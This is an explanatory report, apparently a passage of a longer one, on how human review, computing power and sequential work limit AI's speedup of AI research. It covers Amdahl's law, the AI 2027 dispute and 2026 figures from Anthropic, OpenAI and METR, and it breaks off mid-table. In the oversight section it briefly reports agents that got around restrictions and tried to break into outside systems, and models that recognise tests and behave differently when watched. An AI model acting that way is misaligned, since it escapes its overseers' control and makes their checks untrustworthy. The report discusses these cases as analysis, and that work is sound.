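Organisations often keep human approval even when errors are rare, partly because the average error rate doesn't measure how bad the worst errors are. A hundred minor bugs may do less damage than one change that exposes customers' records, and a team that has never seen such a failure can't estimate how often it will happen.

Liability also limits how far people can cut checking, because when an agent causes harm, a court or regulator will look for a responsible person or company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that agents already act faster and in greater volume than the person legally responsible for them can supervise. Using other agents as monitors does not fully solve this, because the monitors can fail in the same ways, and detecting a problem does not prevent it. Some laws also require a human decision or a named person's signature, whatever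 the error rate. But oversight costs money, and *Regulating AI Agents* notes that it can undermine the main reason for using agents, their ability to work on their own. Code review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues and makes someone responsible for it. A team that stops reading changes loses those benefits even if the changes are correct.

The third reason is that agents sometimes do things that nobody asked for. During 2026, agents at several leading AI companies got around restrictions and tried to break into outside systems, and the companies tightened their supervision in response. Such behaviour undermines the case for sampling, because the two random-sample rows of the table rest on the assumption that faults are accidents, equally likely in reviewed and unreviewed work. An agent that can tell when people are checking may behave well only then. Pistillo and colleagues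 report that models are getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour. At the companies they studied, people still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

A person kept in the process may not catch a problem. To measure how well airport screeners do, US officials insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures they watch and count how many they spot. Pistillo and colleagues propose the same test for AI work, with deliberate flaws planted among agents' changes and proposals. Companies have tested their automated monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers behind them. Until a company runs one, it has no measured catch rate for the people who supervise its agents to compare with the 80% in the sampling example.

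## How does the limit enter forecasts of AI research speed?

AI companies use their own models to develop better ones, and forecasters try to estimate how much this speeds up AI progress. Many start from labour uplift, which is how many times more a researcher produces with AI than without it. The AI research progress multiplier, which is how many times faster the research itself advances, is usually smaller than the uplift. This is because AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and making researchers more productive does not add any.

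### From labour uplift to faster progress

A company that spends its research budget well gets as much from its last dollar of salaries as from its last dollar of computing, so an input's share of the budget shows how much a small increase in that input adds to progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. Suppose labour has a weight of one third and computing power two thirds. If AI makes researchers four times as productive while computing power stays the same, and σ (the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs) is 1, research advances 4^(1/3), or 1.59, times as fast.

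The result depends on how well extra labour can replace missing experiments. This table uses the constant-elasticity formula with the same weights:

| σ between labour and computing power | Progress multiplier at fourfold uplift | Multiplier with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.59 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.78 | no ceiling |

At σ = 0, the uplift adds nothing, because every experiment the chips can run already has the people it needs.

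Many uplift figures cover only coding, so the effect on research as a whole is even smaller. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it four times faster, Amdahl's formula gives an overall labour uplift of 1.6. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between labour and computing power, research then advances only 1.17 times as fast.

Faster research also speeds up only part of AI progress. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a model can be trained to the same level of ability with less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that it triples each year, while the computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold. The combined gain is about 13.5-fold a year. If research ran 1.59 times as fast, algorithmic efficiency would grow 5.7-fold a year and, with the same growth in computing power, the combined gain would be almost 26-fold. Overall progress, measured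 in doublings per year, would be 1.25 times as fast.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. For each of its four milestones, the forecasters estimated how long people would need to reach it from the previous one without help from AI, then shortened that time using a progress multiplier. The last column of the table applies Amdahl's ceiling to each multiplier to give the largest share of the original research time that could stay at its old speed, assuming fixed proportions.

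| Milestone | Years needed without AI's help | Multiplier once reached | Largest share left at old speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 2.5–6 | 5 | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 | 25 | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 250 | 0.4% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 95 | 2,000 | 0.05% |

The last three steps add up to about 117 years of human research. If each step ran only at the multiplier reached at its start, the three would take 1.8 years. In a 40-hour week, 0.4% is less than ten minutes and 0.05% is just over one minute.

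In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the software engineer Steve Newman objected that such speedups are possible only if nearly every step of the research gets faster. Besides designing and running experiments, AI companies collect and clean data, build evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. Newman expected this list to grow as models moved into fields such as law and medicine, which need their own experts. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. He noted that Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast.

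The scenario's supporting text had already covered part of this by describing an imaginary AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law allows at most twice as many experiments, but progress could more than double if the AI chose much better ones.

This is a sound reply to anyone who treats 2 as the ceiling on progress, because Amdahl's formula covers only the number of experiments, not how much each one teaches. It is harder to apply to the later milestones, because if the number of experiments can only double, a multiplier of 250 requires the average experiment to be worth 125 times as much. Newman answered that progress is not simply the product of two factors, since research has many parts and better choices in one won't always make up for delays in another. He also expected AI to learn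 to carry out experiments some time before it learned to choose them well.

Newman had taken the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone to mean an AI that does what people with the job title of AI researcher do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that such a system would probably have to match the best human experts at basically everything except vision. One of the forecasters confirmed that the milestones were meant to cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies currently do to improve AI's research abilities. Under that definition, no slow human step remains to limit the speedup. Newman agreed that his use of Amdahl's law had depended mainly on misreading the milestones, but said he might still question how long it would take to reach them.

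His objection therefore still holds as an argument about when milestones will arrive. Under fixed proportions, an AI that did 95% of research 100 times faster than people but could not do the other 5% would speed up research about 17 times. *AI 2027* would not count this system as a superhuman researcher. The milestone arrives only once people have automated the hardest 5%, with whatever smaller speedup they have by then. The forecasters did expect a modest speedup before the first milestone, between 1.05 and 1.6 times even after AI had matched the best human coders on a benchmark of research tasks.

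### Coding, experiments and judgement

The AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model at the end of 2025. The new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), separates coding, the computing power available for experiments, and "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding lets a company prepare experiments sooner, but the benefit fades as the company runs short of computing power to run them. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it can speed up progress even when the number of experiments is fixed. In the fastest scenarios, taste alone improves quickly enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

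This change pushed the forecast date for full automation of coding about three to five years later. Much of the shift came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, which is the period when Newman's objection applies most strongly.

The dates have since moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

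In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a method based on coding uplift. It assumes that the gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which again gives a date around the middle of 2028. If the current uplift is 1.2 instead, the same calculation gives 33 months. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value for the current uplift.

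The group's full model makes an assumption about the human share that matters more than these figures. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve, and the forecasters set its top above 100%, so that AI can do every coding task once it reaches some finite level of ability. They did this because, with the top at exactly 100%, people would always remain better at some important tasks, which they think is unrealistic. If the curve levelled off at 90% and nothing could replace the remaining tenth, coding uplift could never pass 10, and the Automated Coder would never arrive. Past data can't be used to tell where the curve ends, because its early stages look much the same either way.

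Even full automation of coding might speed research up only modestly. With the earlier weight of one third for labour, σ = 1 throughout and coding as half of the labour, a coding uplift of 20 gives a progress multiplier of 20^(1/6), or 1.65. A much larger multiplier would have to come from better research taste, and there is little evidence on taste. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste. Those tests used tasks with checkable answers, so they are weak evidence about choosing a direction that nobody can evaluate for a year, but they count against Newman's view that research taste would come late.

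Halstead also thinks AI's reliability and honesty could hold coding back if they improve more slowly than its technical skill and that skill can't make up for the difference. People would then keep checking the work even after AI could write all of the code.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if human labour and computing power did not grow. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They measure each link in the process by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%.

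Better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They make the next improvement easier or harder to find directly. They also make AI models more capable, and more capable models speed up research. The strength of this second route is the product of the elasticities along it. Acceleration sustains itself if

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

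Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, and that a 1% gain in algorithms raises capability by 0.5%, while a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.8%. The total is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8), or 0.9, so AI helps, but growth gradually slows unless the company adds people or chips. If a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 1.2% instead, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates even without them.

A human bottleneck lowers the last of these elasticities. Amdahl's formula shows how. At any moment, the percentage gain from a 1% faster AI equals the AI's share of the time that research still takes. When people do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the figures are:

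| AI's speed on its part | Research speedup | Gain from making AI 1% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1 | 0.90% |
| 9 times | 5 | 0.50% |
| 100 times | 9.17 | 0.08% |
| 1,000 times | 9.91 | 0.01% |

Suppose the other links are strong enough that the feedback sustains itself whenever the last column is above 0.5%. Progress then accelerates until the AI works nine times as fast as people and research runs at five times its old speed. After that, the feedback is too weak to sustain itself because people still do a tenth of the work. If people did only 1% of the work, acceleration would last until research ran at about 50 times its old speed. A fixed human share therefore allows a period of self-sustaining acceleration but eventually ends it. The period lasts longer if the human share shrinks while AI improves.

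Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit inside the training process. If training a model requires two computations and AI speeds up only one, the other makes up a growing share of the training cost. Some computations also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Either effect could produce what they call a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates and then stalls.

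One estimate of how close AI companies are to the threshold measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. On past trends, multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. The estimate assumes that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient does the same, and that sustaining a steady rate of improvement after that would take 2.7 times as much research effort. To reach the threshold, 6.5 points of extra capability must therefore supply that 2.7-fold increase, or about 15% more research productivity per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

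The estimate of the actual gain is about 9% per point, based on a fourfold uplift that Anthropic staff reported after a 16-point rise in the index. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A gain of 15% per point would require a nearly twelvefold uplift over those 16 points.

The 9% figure is also based on equating labour uplift with a rise in total research effort. With labour at a third of the weight and σ = 1, a fourfold uplift multiplies research effort by only 1.59, or about 3% per point. That would put companies much further below the threshold than in the published comparison.

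Other uncertainties point in the opposite direction. The 15% depends on how fast algorithms improve compared with research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold annual rise for both, but they also cite higher estimates of algorithmic progress that cover more of the development process.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per index point |
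|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |

The tenfold figure comes from a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, and at that figure even 9% would be enough. The last row is hypothetical, but research effort may well be growing faster than threefold now. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

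The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If productivity had risen only 1.25-fold over the first ten points and then reached fourfold over the last six, the recent gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The gap between 9% and 15% is best treated as a guide to what companies should measure, since plausible changes to the inputs can close it or make it several times wider.

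Acceleration could also be narrow. AI may improve quickly at tasks that machines can check easily, such as making a training program run faster. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this could speed up the search for better algorithms without a matching gain in abilities that matter elsewhere, such as judgement in unfamiliar situations.

### Acceleration with people still involved

Progress can accelerate without anyone removing people from the work, according to Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Burtsev, a researcher at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, asks whether a small improvement in AI's research ability leads to a larger or smaller one in the next generation of models. In his model the answer depends on

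R = χ × a / d

Here a is how much more productive research would become if every useful contribution from a better AI got through, χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next model, and d is the rate at which research gets harder as the field advances. Burtsev writes d as σ, but it has nothing to do with substitution. When R is above 1, improvements grow from one generation to the next.

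Human review enters Burtsev's model through χ, or "operational closure", which is the share of the potential gain that gets through. With a = 3 and d = 2, R is 0.75 if χ is 50% and 1.2 if it is 80%. A company could reach 80% with people reviewing everything if they reviewed it quickly and well. A fully automated company could stay at 50% if its agents produced work that failed evaluation or could not be run safely.

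Burtsev also warns that review can become a bottleneck as output rises. If a company's reviewers can check 100 contributions a week and its AI already produces 100, a better AI raises R only by making each contribution more valuable or easier to check, because any extra contributions would wait for review. His model therefore matches Amdahl's law once reviewers are fully occupied, and predicts larger gains before that point or when review gets faster.

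The time between model generations sets a separate limit. However much research a company does, an improvement can't compound until it has gone into a new model and that model has started contributing to research. In Burtsev's model, the fastest possible growth rate is ln(R)/τ, where τ is the length of this cycle. With R = 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement can double at most once every ten months. If human evaluation and approval take up two of the six months, removing them would cut the doubling time to about seven months, even if they involve only a few days of work.

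In Burtsev's simulations, reaching an illustrative level of human-like general ability takes 24 years with no feedback, 21 years with a = 0.5 and 4.5 years with a = 15. He chose these values to show different patterns, since nobody has measured a, χ or d. He also finds that companies that learn from one another can together pass the threshold when none would alone. Slow review at one company would then not be enough to stop the acceleration if its competitors could use its ideas.

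### Computing power for experiments

One commenter on Newman's post argued that a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times faster, would surely speed up progress in pure mathematics more than a thousandfold. The commenter thought Newman's arguments applied as much to that case as to AI research, and that Newman had paid too little attention to the obvious difference, which is that AI researchers need computing power to test ideas.

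Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) put a similar scenario to five current or former researchers at leading AI companies in March 2024. In the scenario, every employee has 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster, so the company has 900 times as much intellectual labour. It has enough chips to run the copies, and its computing power for experiments and training keeps growing at its usual rate. The researchers guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster, and most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

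The interviewees' range fits the simple formula surprisingly well. With a labour weight of one third and σ = 1, a 900-fold rise in labour gives a multiplier of 9.7. But the interviewees stressed their uncertainty, and the sample was only five people, found through personal contacts. A strict ceiling anywhere up to about 20 would fit their answers equally well.

Researchers disagreed about how far better thinking could stretch a fixed supply of chips. Some expected large gains from stopping failed experiments early, avoiding subtle mistakes and choosing more informative tests. Small experiments would gain most, because most of the effort in them is writing code. One researcher warned that some methods only work on large models. Training with human feedback, for example, might have shown no benefit on GPT-2, although it worked on GPT-3. A company that ran thousands of small tests could miss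 such methods.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues that automation would greatly speed up AI research, based on how much a company would slow down with less labour. It compares three imaginary AI companies with the same total computing. The ordinary one has 4,000 researchers and a year to work, the slow one has 800 average researchers and a week, and the automated one has 200,000 of the best researchers and 50 years of working time. Most people would expect the slow company to get far less done than the ordinary one, and the post's guess is that the ordinary company could match it in a tenth of the time or less. If losing labour hurts that much, gaining it should help about as much, and the post's best guess is that the automated company would be about 20 times faster than the ordinary one.

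This symmetry holds only if σ is close to 1. With a weight of one third on labour and σ = 1, cutting labour 250-fold slows progress 6.3 times, and raising it 2,500-fold speeds progress up 13.6 times, roughly the pattern in the post. With σ = 0.5, the same cut slows progress 84 times, while the same increase speeds it up only 1.5 times. So even if we are sure that the slow company would do badly, we can infer very little about the automated one. The post argues that a low σ is unlikely because computing power for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and there is no special reason for labour to stop helping at today's level.

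A commenter replied that raw computing power may be the wrong measure. If researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, the useful measure is how many such experiments the company can run, and that number has not grown in the same way because the best models have become larger too. The post's author suggested that an automated company could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments at its full size. That might mean using about a thousand times less training compute, a loss the author thought equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress.

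The choice between counting computing power and near-frontier experiments also explains why the estimates of σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* conflict. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies bought far more computing power per researcher, which looks like substitution of computing power for researchers. But each near-frontier experiment became more expensive as models grew, and companies kept paying for them, which suggests they had no good replacement.

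If σ is above 1, research by AI could cause runaway progress as long as the extra effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. If σ is below 1, computing power eventually holds research back, and runaway progress would require algorithms to improve ever faster even with a fixed number of human researchers, a condition the paper finds implausible.

The data cannot show which of the two is right. They cover four companies and 27 yearly observations, and the paper had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90% of its research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The figures may measure different things, but the paper acknowledges that if the true ratio changed over time, the estimate that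 uses near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

Computing power may matter for training as well as for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, each new algorithm improves models only when a company trains on enough chips to use it. AI researchers could then discover better algorithms for years while the models hardly improved. Another explanation for the gap is that companies looked for algorithms suited to large scale because they knew they would soon have more chips. In that case, researchers with a fixed supply would look for different algorithms.

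### Work that has to happen in order

More chips would not remove every limit. Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard forecasting models overestimate how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. Its productivity will not double in ten minutes, however many engineers join the team, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them over several rounds.

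The limit Amdahl described for computers also applies to AI research, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones and some calculations in a training run must wait for others to finish. Suppose a project needs five rounds of experiments that take two weeks each, with two weeks of human planning and analysis before each round. The project takes 20 weeks. If AI does the planning and analysis instantly, it takes ten weeks. Adding more AI researchers would not shorten it further unless they could run some rounds at the same time or replace several rounds with one better experiment.

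Coordination is the other constraint. Extra researchers help only if they avoid repeating one another's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share records immediately. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain. He also notes that copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, so two people who disagree may discover more than a hundred copies of one brilliant researcher.

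Whether the limit prevents runaway progress depends on how quickly companies get better at dividing up research. If this ability grows at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual forecasts still hold. If it grows more slowly than the supply of AI researchers but faster than technology in general, runaway progress still happens, but later. If it grows more slowly than technology in general, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

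The AI Futures Project has started to allow for such delays. Its August 2026 model simulates the training run a company needs before it can use its latest improvements, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead goes further and gives a 25% chance that unknown sequential steps would keep the period from Automated Coder to expert-level AI at six months or longer.

Trammell's argument centers on how fast the useful number of parallel researchers can grow, which has hardly been studied. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, with a fixed amount of time. Researchers could then see at what size the extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

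## What do AI companies' own figures show?

Anthropic and OpenAI published figures in 2026 on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's figures range from an eightfold rise in code to a rough doubling of the pace at which its models improve. If people's work limits the speedup, the effect should show up between those two numbers.

### Code and staff estimates at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025, according to the company's June essay *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic counts lines that reach its production code and can be traced to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic code generators.

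The same essay reports that code merged per engineer has risen eightfold since 2024. Kwa used this figure to derive a lower limit for σ. Anthropic calls the increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" and says it does not reward staff for writing more lines of code.

These two figures are hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote 80% of an eightfold output, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times the whole output of 2024, but engineers who delegate most of their coding are unlikely to type more than they used to. Claude's share would have to be at least 87.5% for the rest to be no larger than the 2024 total, so the tracing probably misses a good deal of Claude's code. The share of lines also doesn't measure hours, since an engineer may spend longer specifying and checking Claude's part than typing the rest.

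In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. The question covered only projects respondents would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the "Cadillac tasks" that people take on because AI makes them quick. Anthropic still expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question and METR has found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

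By October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated their gain at around 12 times in informal polls on the company's Slack. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR gave these polls very little weight because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the company's.

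Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. The fixes helped customers but probably did little to make the next model more capable.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish impressive numbers. It released the essay a week after filing confidentially for a stock market listing, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that some observers suspected hype. The essay's caveats somewhat weaken that suspicion, but the eightfold figure still made headlines.

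### How much of the research AI leads

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no person involved). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the August work was at AL3 or above, with none at AL5.

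Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models made the ratings. If the models overrated AI's contribution, the 26% is too high. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the 26% figure, provided any overrating was similar in both months.

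People supervising work at AL4 can't follow every step. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and software checked their actions before they ran.

Amdahl's formula can turn the index into a speedup only if the percentages are shares of the old working time, which Anthropic does not assume. If they are, and the 26% of work that Claude leads now takes no human time, the speedup would be 1/0.74, or 1.35, with everything else at its old speed. If the 64% at AL3 ran twice as fast and the last 10% at its old speed, the speedup would be 2.4. If the AL3 work ran five times as fast, it would be 4.4. The overall speedup therefore depends more on how much faster people work when they collaborate with Claude, which the index does not measure, than on the 26% that Claude leads.

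OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June, agents were still doing less work than people.

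If an agent-workday also means eight hours, someone who supervised all day could spend an average of about 19 minutes on each hour of agent work. But usage varies widely. By mid-August, the median researcher who uses coding agents used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, while researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The heaviest users must be spending far less than 19 minutes on each hour of agent work, or leaving much of the output unread.

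According to Irtafax's Ukrainian-language news report *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, OpenAI looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and found that someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of those that agents completed successfully over six months. The figure covers only successes, so it leaves out the human time lost on failed tasks. It also doesn't include the length of each intervention, so a one-line answer counts the same as an hour of repairs. Agents rarely did high-level planning.

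OpenAI does not expect the overall pace of its research to increase as fast as these measures. It says tasks that are hard to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' work and could slow progress, which is Amdahl's argument.

### Handing over a whole project

The companies' figures describe people working with agents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what agents achieve alone. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credits for chips and full access to the web, but it could not look up the papers' findings because they were unpublished. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agent's work as they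 would a conference submission.

The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but then ruled them out using small hand-made or synthetic datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course, and finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

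AI reviewers had spotted many of the problems. The agents put their drafts through dozens of rounds of AI review and revision, and not one review recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. More automated review would not have helped much, because the agents lacked the judgement to start again.

The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared. They have not yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5. The study also deliberately kept people out of the work, so it can't show how much human time the projects needed. A researcher who checked in at the tenth hour and told the agent to use real data might have saved one project, or might have had to step in every few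 hours.

Agents do much better when someone has already defined success. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

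Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. It picked 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher was about to take a wrong turn, and asked Claude models for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's own move 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from five months earlier. But on 127 moments when the researcher's move was strong, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Like the rejected papers, this suggests that AI often improves on a researcher's mistakes but seldom on a good decision.

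### The pace of progress

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration of progress attributable to AI. In its July document on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross this threshold and was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. Estimates of the speedup then rose quickly. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in September, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times.

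In November METR published the first outside estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers had spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, they found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

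METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of it to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's Spanish-language report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions.

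METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes models that Anthropic has not released, three of which finished training between July and October. thezvi notes that with only the public models, one could argue that scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise rose at the usual rate. METR also considered that its index may exaggerate real improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

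Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up the research but thought it hard to say exactly how much, and he promised an analysis from the company.

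There are still reasons to take the estimate seriously. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. After seeing private data, METR concluded that the risk report Anthropic published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its "dramatic" threshold.

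### Why the code grew faster than the progress

The figures count different things and start from different baselines:

| Figure | What it covers | Compared with | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times the code | Lines merged per engineer per day | 2024 | Anthropic's code records |
| 4 times the output | Median of 130 research staff, March 2026 | No AI | Staff estimates |
| 12 times the output | Users of the best internal model, October 2026 | No AI | Informal Slack polls |
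| 26% of work led by AI | Anthropic's AI research and development | Under 1% in February | Ratings by Anthropic's models |
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | OpenAI's research organisation | Below 1 in June | OpenAI's usage records |
| 1.9 times the pace | Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models | Pace before October 2025 | METR's analysis |

Different baselines explain a little of the gap. Staff compare working with AI to working without it, but METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, includes eight months at the end when Claude Code was available. If AI was already making progress 10% faster on average in that period, METR's figure of 1.9 would become 2.1 relative to no AI.

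Inflated measures explain more of the gap. Kwa's correction for AI's wordier code lowers the eightfold figure to about 4.4, close to the March poll result. Staff estimates may well be too high also. But METR's index may overstate progress, so correcting every measure could lower the figures on both sides and still leave a gap.

Low-value work is harder to distinguish from a human bottleneck, because either would produce a lot of output and little progress. The 800 error fixes are one case. A commenter on Kwa's note describes another, in which a team tests more product ideas, more cheaply, but finds good ones about as often as before. Similarly, Anthropic reports having far more new ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue. If most of those ideas are poor, the company loses little by dropping them, but if many are good, the human step of choosing between them holds back progress. Anthropic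 does not report how good the unused ideas are.

Limited computing power alone could explain the whole gap. The table applies the previous section's formula to the staff estimates, taken at face value, and assumes a labour weight of one third, σ = 1 and training compute growing 4.5-fold a year. The last two columns give the overall pace of progress for two estimates of how fast algorithms normally improve. The sixfold row uses half the October figure.

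| Staff estimate | Research speed | Pace if algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year | Pace if it normally rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times (March) | 1.59 | 1.25 | 1.36 |
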